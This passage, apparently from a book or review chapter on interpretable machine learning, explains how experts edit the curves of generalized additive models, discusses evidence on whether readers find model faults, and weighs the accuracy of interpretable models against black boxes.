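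Other oddities came from the way hospitals had recorded the data. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve over that range was not based on any data. If another hospital entered a true rate of 80, the score would be arbitrary. A reasonable repair would be to give the whole gap the same score as 0, since most of those patients presumably had rates in the gap, but Caruana and colleagues left open what the risk there should be.

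The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The drop was probably overfitting, because the data include very few patients that old. But a strange pattern is not always an error. Among patients with cancer, the model gave the youngest the highest risk, which Caruana and colleagues thought was probably real and due to cancers that began in childhood.

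### A program for editing curves

In 2015 an editor needed to write code to change a GA2M. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that shows each curve in a web browser and lets users select part of it with the mouse. It has four main tools:

- *Deletion* sets the selected scores to zero.
- *Alignment* gives all the selected bins the score of the leftmost or rightmost one, or their average.
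- *Interpolation* replaces the selected part with a straight line between its ends.
- *Monotone fitting* makes the selected part only rise or only fall, while changing it as little as possible.

Monotone fitting uses a method called isotonic regression. For a curve that should rise, it solves

$$\min_{g_1\le g_2\le\dots\le g_m}\ \sum_{b=1}^{m} n_b\,(g_b-f_b)^2$$

where $f_b$ is the old score of bin $b$, $g_b$ is the new one, and $n_b$ is the number of patients in the bin. Suppose four neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and contain 10, 30, 10 and 20 patients. The third score is out of order, so the method merges the second and third bins at their weighted average, 0.45, and leaves the other two alone. The average score over the region does not change. Interpolation would have drawn a line from 0.2 to 0.6 regardless of where the patients were.

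GAM Changer is also designed to prevent careless edits. After every change, one panel recalculates accuracy, AUC and the number of each kind of error for all patients, those in the selected region, or a subgroup such as women. Another panel compares the affected patients with the whole training set on every other feature and lists the biggest differences first. It shows, for example, that an edit to the scores of very old patients mostly affects women. The program saves each edit with the time and a message explaining the reason, lets users go back to any earlier version, and requires them to confirm every edit before they save the model.

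### Edits by physicians

A physician on the team had trained a model on data from 26,564 children to predict who should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.865. It had learned from records of doctors' treatment decisions, so some of its patterns could reflect their habits. The physician edited the model while discussing each change with three researchers on a video call.

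The risk rose at both low and high temperatures, as expected, but it also had a peak around 96°F. There is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician interpolated across the peak. Between 100 and 104°F the curve was flat, except for a dip above 103°F. The dip might have come from doctors waiting to see whether drugs brought the fever down before they treated for sepsis. The physician flattened it and used monotone fitting to remove several smaller dips at higher temperatures. The physician said it would be "a catastrophe" if a child whose temperature fell in one of those dips died.

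The choice of tool mattered for breathing rate, where the scores fluctuated for children who were breathing faster than normal for their age. Either interpolation or monotone fitting would have removed the fluctuations, but monotone fitting also kept a nearly flat part of the curve that interpolation would have replaced with a steady rise. This plateau covered rates that are common in children with asthma or a mild lung infection, who rarely need sepsis treatment.

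The edit to blood pressure was more of a value judgement. The model's risk score peaked at 15 units below normal and fell for even lower readings, which makes no medical sense. However, only 19 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program were more than 20 units below normal, and those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the scores for all readings below −15 to the peak anyway, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis. The physician kept a sudden rise in risk at implausibly high readings for the same reason. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

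The team also edited a GAM for pneumonia trained on the same 14,199 patients. The model's predicted risk fell so sharply after age 100 that patients over 100 had about the same score as people 30 years younger. Patients this old may be unusually hardy, but the physicians did not want to withhold care on such thin evidence, so the team gave them the same score as slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and caused two survivors to be misclassified, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Even a serious mistake in such a small group would barely change overall accuracy, so the program reports results for the selected patients separately.

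The risk of death also jumped by 4.89 percentage points between ages 86 and 87. The team replaced the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the scores of patients just under 87. Finally, they deleted the asthma term, so asthma no longer lowered the score. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative, because asthmatics without intensive care probably have a higher risk than average.

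For both models, the 5,000 patients came from the training data, so they are not an independent test. New patients from the same hospitals would not be a reliable test either. If asthmatics there still go straight to intensive care, the original asthma term will predict their deaths better than the edited one, even though it is more dangerous to use for deciding admissions. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on such data as secondary, and planned to follow the edited sepsis model's performance in a large hospital.

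### What data scientists thought of editing

Wang and colleagues then asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, and most said they would like to use it at work. The sample was friendly because the researchers had recruited from users of a GAM library, but the participants' accounts of their own work are informative.

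All of them had seen curves that made no sense, and many had to address them. Two of those in finance cited the Adverse Action Notice Requirement, which obliges lenders to explain decisions to loan applicants. A rejected applicant may call to ask why, and an employee then has to give a reason that sounds sensible. Others edited models to match what physicians or business partners expected. One found that forcing curves to be monotone and removing small bumps made models more accurate in use.

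They had been doing this less directly. One removed features whose curves looked wrong, and another trained many versions and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends. A third wrote a program that smoothed the curves automatically. At one company, the legal team decided which features to keep after looking at the model's behaviour.

Two participants had reservations. One thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern than to edit it. The other worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", but liked the edit history as a record for auditors. Retraining until the pattern looks right still relies on someone's judgement, and it may leave less of a record than an edit with a message attached.

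The participants also disagreed about one curve. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of loans. Two of these five removed the pattern anyway, so their edits went beyond correcting errors. One wanted a monotone curve and expected other features to capture inexperience, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant would have asked finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out the bumps.

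### Rules, trees and points

Other interpretable models are also easy to change, but their parts are less independent than the curves of a GAM.

In a *rule list*, the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction, so removing a rule passes its cases on to the rules below. Suppose a list for pneumonia predicts low risk if the patient has asthma, otherwise high risk if blood oxygen is low, and otherwise low risk. Deleting the asthma rule corrects the prediction for asthmatics with low oxygen, but the other asthmatics reach the last rule and are still classed as low risk. To admit all asthmatics, the editor has to change the first rule to "high risk". A hospital could place the same override on top of a black box, but with a rule list the editor can also read what the remaining rules do.

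A *sparse tree* is a small decision tree, in which a short series of questions leads to a prediction at the end of each branch. Changing the prediction at the end of one branch affects only the cases that reach it. Removing a question is harder. If the first question is whether the patient has asthma, the questions that follow may differ depending on the answer, so the editor has to either use one half of the tree for every patient or retrain the tree without the asthma question. The same feature may also appear in several branches.

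A *scoring system* adds up small whole numbers of points, so a doctor can do the sum by hand. It is the closest of the three to a GAM. Suppose a hospital admits patients with at least 4 points, and asthma counts as −1. Changing this to +1 gives every asthmatic two more points, so those who used to score 2 or 3 are now admitted and nobody else's decision changes. But the editor can change the points only by whole numbers, and one point may be too large a correction.

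### Constraints before training and edits after it

Developers can specify a curve's shape in advance instead of correcting it afterwards. The most common requirement is monotonicity. For example, a lender may require that the predicted risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments rises. Regulations may require monotonicity in financial models, according to *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the editing program.

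In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) argue that being able to read a model does not in itself let experts put their knowledge into it. They built a GAM that accepts four kinds of constraint. Developers can require a curve to rise or fall throughout, or to bend in only one direction, for example so that each extra minute of travel matters less than the one before. They can keep a feature out of pair functions, so that a single curve shows its whole effect. They can require smooth curves, which have a meaningful slope at every point, unlike the steps of an EBM. In models with several outputs, they can choose which features affect each output.

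Training with a constraint differs from editing mainly in that it fits all the other curves around the constraint. This can recover some of the lost accuracy, but the forbidden pattern can also come back through a related feature such as wheezing, as it can when developers drop asthma from a network's inputs. Editing a curve after training leaves the others unchanged, so the edit's direct effect is known exactly, but the other curves don't compensate for any lost accuracy.

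A constraint also requires someone to think of the problem beforehand. The pneumonia team could have required that asthma never lower the risk, but only because they already knew about asthma. They would not have thought of the gap in the heart rates. Someone editing a trained model sees the unconstrained curve first, including any evidence for the strange part. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, an official example for the library that provides EBMs, trains a model without constraints and then makes its age curve monotone with one line of code. This may not make the total risk monotone if the model also has pair functions. If the age curve rises by 0.2 between 60 and 70 but a function of age and cancer falls by 0.3 for cancer patients, their total risk still falls with age.

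Monotonicity can also be enforced in a model that people cannot read. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) studied credit models made of many decision trees, which people generally cannot read as a whole. Koklev compares models trained with and without the constraints on five public datasets, and defines the price as the relative change in a performance measure when the constraints are added. If AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79, the price would be 1.25%. A bank that knows in which direction an input should move the prediction can enforce this in a black box, but it cannot inspect the model curve by curve, find a fault it did not expect and change only that part.

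Developers can also influence a model through its training settings. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes an automatic search for settings that give an EBM a high AUC while reducing the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. The average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.437 to 0.140, while AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. But the search also chose how much weight to give the gap, so it could improve its score by lowering that weight. A smaller contribution from sex also does not guarantee more equal predictions, since other features can act as proxies for sex. An editor who wanted no direct contribution from sex could delete the terms that use it.

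### Edits in earth science

Researchers have recently tried editing models outside medicine and finance, with mixed results. Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. It predicts *lateral spreading*, in which shaking weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways, often towards a river. Shallow groundwater should make this more likely, but the model lowered the score where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at two of them. The model also lowered the score for strong shaking combined with shallow groundwater.

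For groundwater and shaking, the researchers fitted a smooth monotone curve to the parts of each original curve that agreed with physics, then replaced the whole original with it. For distance to the river they drew a single step by hand, because being next to a river matters much more than being slightly closer to one. They then built new pair functions by adding the edited curves together and rescaling the result to the range of the old function. They replaced the old scores only where the two functions differed by more than 40% of that range. For groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the function.

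The edits made the model's physics more realistic, but its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and its AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. They corrected 56 of the original model's errors on the test sites and introduced 109 new ones, mostly false alarms. For example, one site near the river had strong shaking but no spreading. The original model scored the combination of proximity and shaking at −3.7 and correctly predicted no spreading, while the edited model scored it at +3.2 and wrongly predicted spreading. Hsiao and colleagues defend the edited model's logic and suggest that the original was right for the wrong reason, because it was compensating for missing information such as soil type.

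That may be true, but the case for the edit is weaker than it was for asthma. The asthma pattern depended on intensive care, which the patients would lose if a hospital used the model for admissions. Soil type will still matter in the next earthquake, so a pattern that stands in for it may continue to help, at least around Christchurch. The edited model might do better in a place with different soil, but the Christchurch test cannot show that. The method for the pair functions also counts some effects twice. It fills parts of a pair function with the sum of the separate curves, but a pair function is supposed to contain only what those curves leave out.

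Mitchell and colleagues edited a model to give it a different task. They wanted to find *overshooting tops*, domes of cloud that rise above a thunderstorm and often accompany severe weather, in satellite images. They had no labels for these, so they trained an EBM on labels for convection, the rising air that produces storms, and then edited it. They flattened a spike in the brightness curve that came from small low clouds and dark areas. They also changed the curve for cloud texture, so that weak texture counted against a detection and strong texture counted for more.

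The edited model found 14.4% of the pixels labelled as convection, up from 7.0%, and the share of its detections that matched the labels fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. It flagged more than twice as many pixels as before, but these figures are a poor guide to whether that is an improvement, because even a perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most convection. The example images are more useful. In one, the model confused an overshooting top with other cold, textured clouds nearby, and Mitchell and colleagues could see from the curves that no edit would fix this. An EBM could not tell them apart using these three features, though a model able to learn more complex relationships might have.

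They also found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse. They advise making a first round of edits using only the training data and then checking them on other data, never making a major change because of a single image, and consulting subject experts. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly proposes training the most accurate EBM first and then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

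### Language models as assistants

Reading dozens of curves takes time, and a language model can do some of the reading. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) had language models look for patterns that contradict background knowledge, suggest reasons for them, and propose edits to remove them.

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that turns each curve into a list of ranges and scores and gives it to the language model as text. Additivity helps here too, because the language model can read the curves one at a time. The full pneumonia GAM took up 43,592 tokens (short pieces of text), which was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, but no single curve needed more than 2,345.

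GPT-4 read the right value from a curve in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 monotone curves but wrongly called 9 of 50 others monotone, though most of those 9 were close to it. When the researchers asked it for surprising patterns in the curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, it noted that the predicted risk of death fell at very high levels. It suggested that there might be too few such patients, or that they received more aggressive care. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful.

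A language model might only be repeating what it knows about the subject. To check this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the scores for men and women in a model of who survived the *Titanic*. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male raised the chance of survival in the altered model, and called the result counterintuitive. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and the researchers say human experts still have to verify the answers. GPT-4 is an old model, so misread values are probably a smaller problem now. Deciding whether the creatinine curve needs repair is still hard, because the two explanations call for different edits. If there are too few patients, levelling off the curve may be enough. If aggressive care is responsible, the risk without that care could be much higher than any point on the curve.

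Language models can now find many faults in models that people cannot read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model that could only submit inputs and see the outputs found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 models (96%), with the same result in all three blinded runs on each model. It also described the models more faithfully than an additive surrogate that an analyst had fitted. A script written for the purpose also found nearly every flaw, so the flaws may have been easy to find by querying the models systematically.

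The same audit gives a reason for caution about automatic repairs. The language model also labeled some relationships as unexpected, and only about one in nine held up in later patients. That was twice the rate for random pairs, but an editor who treated every unexpected relationship as a discovery about patients would usually be wrong.

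## Do people who can read a model find its mistakes, and are their edits sound?

The physicians who edited the sepsis and pneumonia models were looking for faults, and they worked through the curves with researchers. Most people who use a readable model will instead see it next to a case they have to decide, with little time to study it. The argument for readable models often assumes that these users, too, will notice when the model is wrong.

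### A model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested that assumption in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature version was

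$$\text{price} = 350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000\times\text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, a fault that anyone can find in the formula. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms, which the model prices at about $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000.

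The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model to help them. The others practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003).

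The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction, but their estimates were further from the true price. People without any model did better on this apartment than people with one. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results.

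Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people busy with the weights did not notice that the apartment was odd. Another possible cause is that people who understood the model had just written down a high guess of its prediction, which may have pulled their own estimate upwards. People with the hidden model wrote down a lower guess, apparently because they expected the model to allow for the strange layout.

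In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights then did no measurable harm. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the step of guessing the model's prediction and warned half of them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who did not, so guessing the model's prediction cannot fully explain the effect. The difference was not significant among those who were warned. This fits the overload theory, although the warning also meant that participants didn't have to notice the unusual combination themselves.

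The participants were lay people recruited online, working with one simple model and one kind of decision. They judged single predictions, and nobody asked them to inspect the whole model or let them change it. The researchers read the model's weights, saw that bathrooms counted for too much, and used this to design the strange apartments, which they say would have been harder with a black box. So people who searched the model for a fault found one, while people pricing apartments often missed its effects. A hospital that relies on readable models should therefore have someone examine them before use, rather than expect doctors to catch the errors at the bedside.

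### Doctors reading risk curves

Experts who examine a model in advance may still disagree about what is wrong with it. For *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care. They asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review eight of its functions, chosen so that four agreed with medical knowledge and four contradicted it.

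The doctors had seen only a ten-minute video about such models, yet they read them fairly well. They correctly judged 83% of statements about the functions, for example that a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than one of 30. Guessing would have scored 50%. Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in training 78%.

The doctors then had to decide which functions the final model should include. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement, because the question leaves much room for interpretation. Some doctors kept most functions and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only what matched their medical knowledge. But a hospital that edits a model has to make this decision, and on this evidence the result would depend heavily on which doctor it asked.

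The study did not measure whether the doctors' choices would have made the model safer. Each doctor answered alone and could only keep or delete a curve. They might have agreed more if they could have redrawn the curves or discussed their answers.

More recent reports suggest that expert review is useful while a model is still being developed. *Human AI co design refines clinical prediction models* describes experts reviewing risk factors proposed by an AI agent. The experts noticed that the agent had concentrated on the patients and neglected the surgery, and widening the search improved measured performance. They also found some concepts so vague that clinicians might interpret them differently. But these experts were choosing what should go into a model, which is easier to discuss than the shape of a curve. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical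 Diagnosis* (2026) reports that explanations of single predictions, in this case skin diagnoses, help some users and mislead others, depending on their expertise. None of this work tested whether experts found and corrected a fault planted in a readable model, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heatmaps and image networks.

### Models too large to read

Eight functions are a small part of most models. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. A doctor who spent one minute on each term would need 74 hours to read them all, and would have to remember the early ones while reading the late ones. Weld and Bansal warn that the number of possible pair functions grows with the square of the number of features. The 46 features in the pneumonia data can form 1,035 pairs, and the features in the readmission data can form nearly eight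 million, though training keeps only a few.

Caruana and colleagues propose sorting the terms by importance, because a few usually matter a great deal and most matter little. They suggest several measures, including how much the AUC falls without the term and the largest contribution it makes to any patient's score, and recommend a combination. The choice of measure affects which faults a reader will find. If a term wrongly lowers the predicted risk of one patient in a thousand, deleting it will barely change the AUC, so it would rank near the bottom by the first measure. It would rank near the top by the second if the error is large.

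Developers can also build a smaller model. Hegselmann and colleagues reduced 714 features to 34 and kept 34 of the 561 possible pair functions, which gave 68 terms. The AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.850. The smaller model was still awkward to read in places because some bins were too narrow to see on the screen, some curves had spikes, and many pair functions showed only a weak effect.

The model also included several overlapping measures of consciousness. It had one function for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale and others for the scores that make up the total, such as the score for eye opening. A reader who looks at only one of these functions will misjudge the effect of consciousness on risk. When features are this closely related, people have to read and edit their terms as a group.

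### When a fault moves to another feature

Suppose a linear model lowers the score by 0.3 for patients with asthma and gives wheezing no weight. Of the patients who wheeze, 60% have asthma, compared with 5% of the rest. A hospital that wants to remove the fault can delete the asthma term from the trained model, or drop asthma from the data and retrain it.

If it retrains, the new model can no longer see who has asthma, but it can see who wheezes. The average effect of asthma among wheezing patients is −0.3 × 0.60 = −0.18, and among the others it is −0.3 × 0.05 = −0.015. The model fits these averages by giving wheezing a weight equal to the difference:

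$$w_{\text{wheeze}} = -0.3\times(0.60-0.05) = -0.165$$

and lowering its baseline by 0.015. The calculation is exact for ordinary linear regression and a close approximation for log odds when the effects are this small. The table shows how much each version changes the score, compared with a model that ignores both conditions.

| Patient | Original model | Asthma dropped, model retrained | Asthma term deleted |
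|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | −0.3 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Asthma only | −0.3 | −0.015 | 0 |
| Wheezing only | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.015 | 0 |

Retraining leaves more than half of the fault in place for asthmatics who wheeze. It also makes people who wheeze for other reasons look safer than they are, although they never received the special care that asthmatics did. Deleting the term removes the fault completely.

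Deleting the asthma term worked here because it contained the whole fault. Suppose the records also list inhaler prescriptions, nearly all of them for asthmatics, and training has split the effect evenly, giving −0.15 to each term. Deleting the asthma term would then remove only half of the fault. The editor would also have to notice and delete the inhaler term, which is easier to overlook.

Related terms can also have opposite effects on predicted risk, and then retraining may be better than editing the model by hand. Suppose that for a deeply unconscious patient, the total coma score adds 1.0 to the risk and the eye-opening score subtracts 0.8, so together they add a sensible 0.2. An editor who looks only at the eye-opening term, which makes unconsciousness seem protective, might delete it and so raise the combined effect from 0.2 to 1.0. If the two scores nearly always move together, a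 model retrained without the eye-opening score would give the total score a weight close to 0.2.

Weld and Bansal suggest using retraining differently, to add the missing information. If the data recorded whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, the model could attribute the lower risk to that care, and asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. This could correct the asthma, wheezing and inhaler terms together. When scoring a new patient for admission, the hospital would set the feature to "no specialist care". But the method needs enough asthmatics who did not receive such care. If every asthmatic received it, the model cannot separate the effect of the disease from that of the treatment.

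### Different curves from the same data

Whether a fault ends up in one term or several depends partly on how the model is trained. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of training a GAM on ten datasets. The four best had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves often differed.

The standard EBM works through the features in turn, so related features tend to share an effect. A "greedy" variant always improves the feature that reduces the error most, so it assigns to strong features some effects that the standard version would assign to weaker ones. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the greedy model showed little or no effect of race, while the standard version and a GAM made of smooth curves called splines both showed a much larger one. The greedy model had an AUC of 0.745 and the spline model 0.743, a difference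 far smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Chang and colleagues point out that a greedy model may move a racial pattern into features related to race. Someone who read only the greedy model might therefore conclude that race did not matter. Deleting its race term would then change almost nothing, and an auditor might wrongly take the deletion as proof that the model was fair.

Dropping a sensitive feature before training can also increase error more for some groups than for others. Chang and colleagues removed race from a model that predicts income and retrained it. The prediction error, measured by a score that penalizes confident mistakes, rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for Native Americans, who made up 311 of the 32,561 people in the data. The figures for COMPAS are less reliable because the data include only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants.

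The training method also affects which faults a reader can see. In intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, so that people just above a threshold die less often than people just below it. The spline model smoothed the dips away, so a physician reading it would have found nothing to correct, even though the treatment effect still influenced its curve.

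Another feature, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, had a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. Someone preparing the data had replaced missing measurements, mostly for healthier patients, with the average value, which was 332. The spline curve could not drop that suddenly, so it bent over the whole range from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients who really had those values. An editor who saw only the smooth curve would have struggled to work out what was wrong.

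Jagged curves are not always more accurate. Chang and colleagues also created artificial outcomes from known curves and checked which methods recovered them. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, tree-based models still learned a jump at 225. On a worst-case score for recovering the known curves, where 100 is best, EBMs averaged 38, splines 35, and a method that favours flat stretches 54. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based GAMs on balance, but EBMs finished only half a point ahead of another tree-based method in their combined ranking.

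An editor can therefore train several kinds of GAM and compare them. The method may have produced a strange dip that appears in only one, while a dip that appears in all of them is probably in the data, though the editor still has to find out why.

### How to tell whether an edit was right

Test patients from the same hospital are a poor check on the asthma edit, because they share the bias that it is meant to remove. Suppose that 8% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they receive intensive care, and 15% would die if they stayed at home. The original model predicts 8% for each of them, and an edited model predicts 12%. If the true rate is $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the average squared error is

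$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first part comes from chance and is the same for both models. The second is the model's own error.

| Patients | Original model (8%) | Edited model (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the hospital's records, where 8% die | 0.0736 | 0.0752 |
| The same patients at home, where 15% would die | 0.1324 | 0.1284 |

The original model fits the hospital's records better than the edited one. But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs a prediction of the patient's risk without intensive care, and the hospital has no data on that. Records from another hospital would have the same problem if it also sent asthmatics to intensive care.

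A loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence against such an edit, but it isn't evidence for it either. An editor who misunderstood the disease would also make the model less accurate, and could defend the edit in the same way.

The evidence an editor needs depends on what caused the strange pattern. If the cause was chance, data from new patients can reveal that. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump in pneumonia risk at age 86 appears again. If the cause was how the hospital recorded its data, as with the value of 332, someone can check how it handled missing measurements. If treatment caused the pattern, the editor needs to know what would have happened without the treatment, which ordinary test data can't show.

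Doctors know that asthma does not protect the lungs, so they can be confident that the original asthma term has the wrong sign, but they may not know how large the corrected term should be. Wang and colleagues set it to zero and say that only further experiments can show whether it needs more adjustment. Data on asthmatics who received ordinary care would help to estimate its size, as long as these patients were otherwise similar to those who received intensive care. If doctors sent only the mildest cases home, comparing the two groups would make home care look safer than it is.

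A randomised trial would give the strongest evidence. Cooper and colleagues rejected assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, but a hospital could randomise which doctors see the edited model's score and leave them free to overrule it. Comparing deaths and admissions between the two groups' patients would show whether the edited model helps in practice. It would not show whether each edit was correct, and even a large trial could miss a fault that affects few patients.

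Simply monitoring the edited model after a hospital adopts it can be misleading. If doctors admit asthmatics because the model rates them as high-risk, and treatment saves them, the new records will again show that few asthmatics die. The edited model will then seem to overestimate their risk, and retraining it on those records will bring back the original fault.

Some edits also express a preference, like the physician's choices about blood pressure in the sepsis model, so no experiment can fully justify them. An experiment can measure how many false alarms and missed cases an edit causes, but it can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

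### Writing prejudice into a model

Someone who can edit a model can overrule the data for bad reasons as well as good ones. For example, a loan officer who distrusts applicants from one neighbourhood could raise their predicted risk and describe the change as expert knowledge. One of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer worried about this kind of abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users could use the program to add harmful bias or deliberately manipulate predictions.

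Their safeguards are the edit history and the feedback on how each change affects different groups. The history helps an auditor find out who changed what, and the stated reason, but only if the company keeps it and lets the auditor see it. The feedback is good at exposing careless edits but less useful against prejudice that is also in the data. If past loan officers wrongly refused or harshly treated people from the neighbourhood, the prejudiced edit may match the records and appear to improve accuracy, while an edit that makes the model fairer could appear to reduce it.

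Forbidding edits to a GAM's curves would not keep prejudice out of the model, because developers can also introduce it through their choice of training data, features and outcome to predict. Edits are at least easy to inspect, since anyone with both versions can subtract one curve from the other to see whose scores changed and by how much.

Wang and colleagues call for guidelines on editing, research into how to audit and regulate it, and the involvement of people whom the edited models will affect. Given how much the twelve German doctors disagreed, a hospital could also ask several experts to judge each suspicious curve separately before discussing it, and record how far they agreed. If they disagree as much as those doctors did, the hospital should investigate the curve before anyone redraws it.

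## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

A person can correct a readable model, but a hospital or bank may prefer a black box if it makes fewer mistakes. Caruana and colleagues begin their 2015 paper with the usual view that machine learning often forces a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. Their examples of accurate but hard-to-read models include neural networks, *random forests* (which average many decision trees) and *boosted trees* (which add up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones).

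Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns are meaningful features, such as age or the number of prior offences. She says once someone has prepared such data carefully, logistic regression or a rule list often predicts about as well as a neural network or boosted trees. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and no data behind it.

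She also argues that reading a model can make it more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables that went back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and reprocessing the data. The most accurate models they found were small and had meaningful features.

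The New York project had no second team working only with black boxes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading the models. A team could also use a readable model to clean up its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data. Rudin's argument therefore supports reading models during development more strongly than it supports using a readable model afterwards.

### Hospitals, courts and lenders

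Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on the much larger hospital readmission data. The table gives each model's AUC.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Replacing straight lines with curves raised the AUC by 0.011 for pneumonia and 0.027 for readmission. Adding pair functions raised it by only 0.003 or 0.004 more. The table omits neural networks, but the paper reports that those of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them level with the GA2M.

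The pneumonia test set contained 4,352 patients, of whom roughly 470 died. With so few deaths, chance could shift each AUC by about 0.01, so the GA2M's top score is weak evidence that it predicts better than the other models. The results show that the additive form did not noticeably reduce accuracy on either task.

A model can lose more accuracy when it is made short enough to read. The readmission GA2M that matched boosted trees has more than 4,000 terms. When Hegselmann and colleagues shortened their intensive-care model, its AUC fell by 0.022.

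Much shorter models do well on some problems. The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest came from a program called CORELS, which looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first part is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time and then remove unhelpful ones one at a time, without looking for the best combination, so they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS can rule out huge numbers of lists without trying them, and it found the best possible list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

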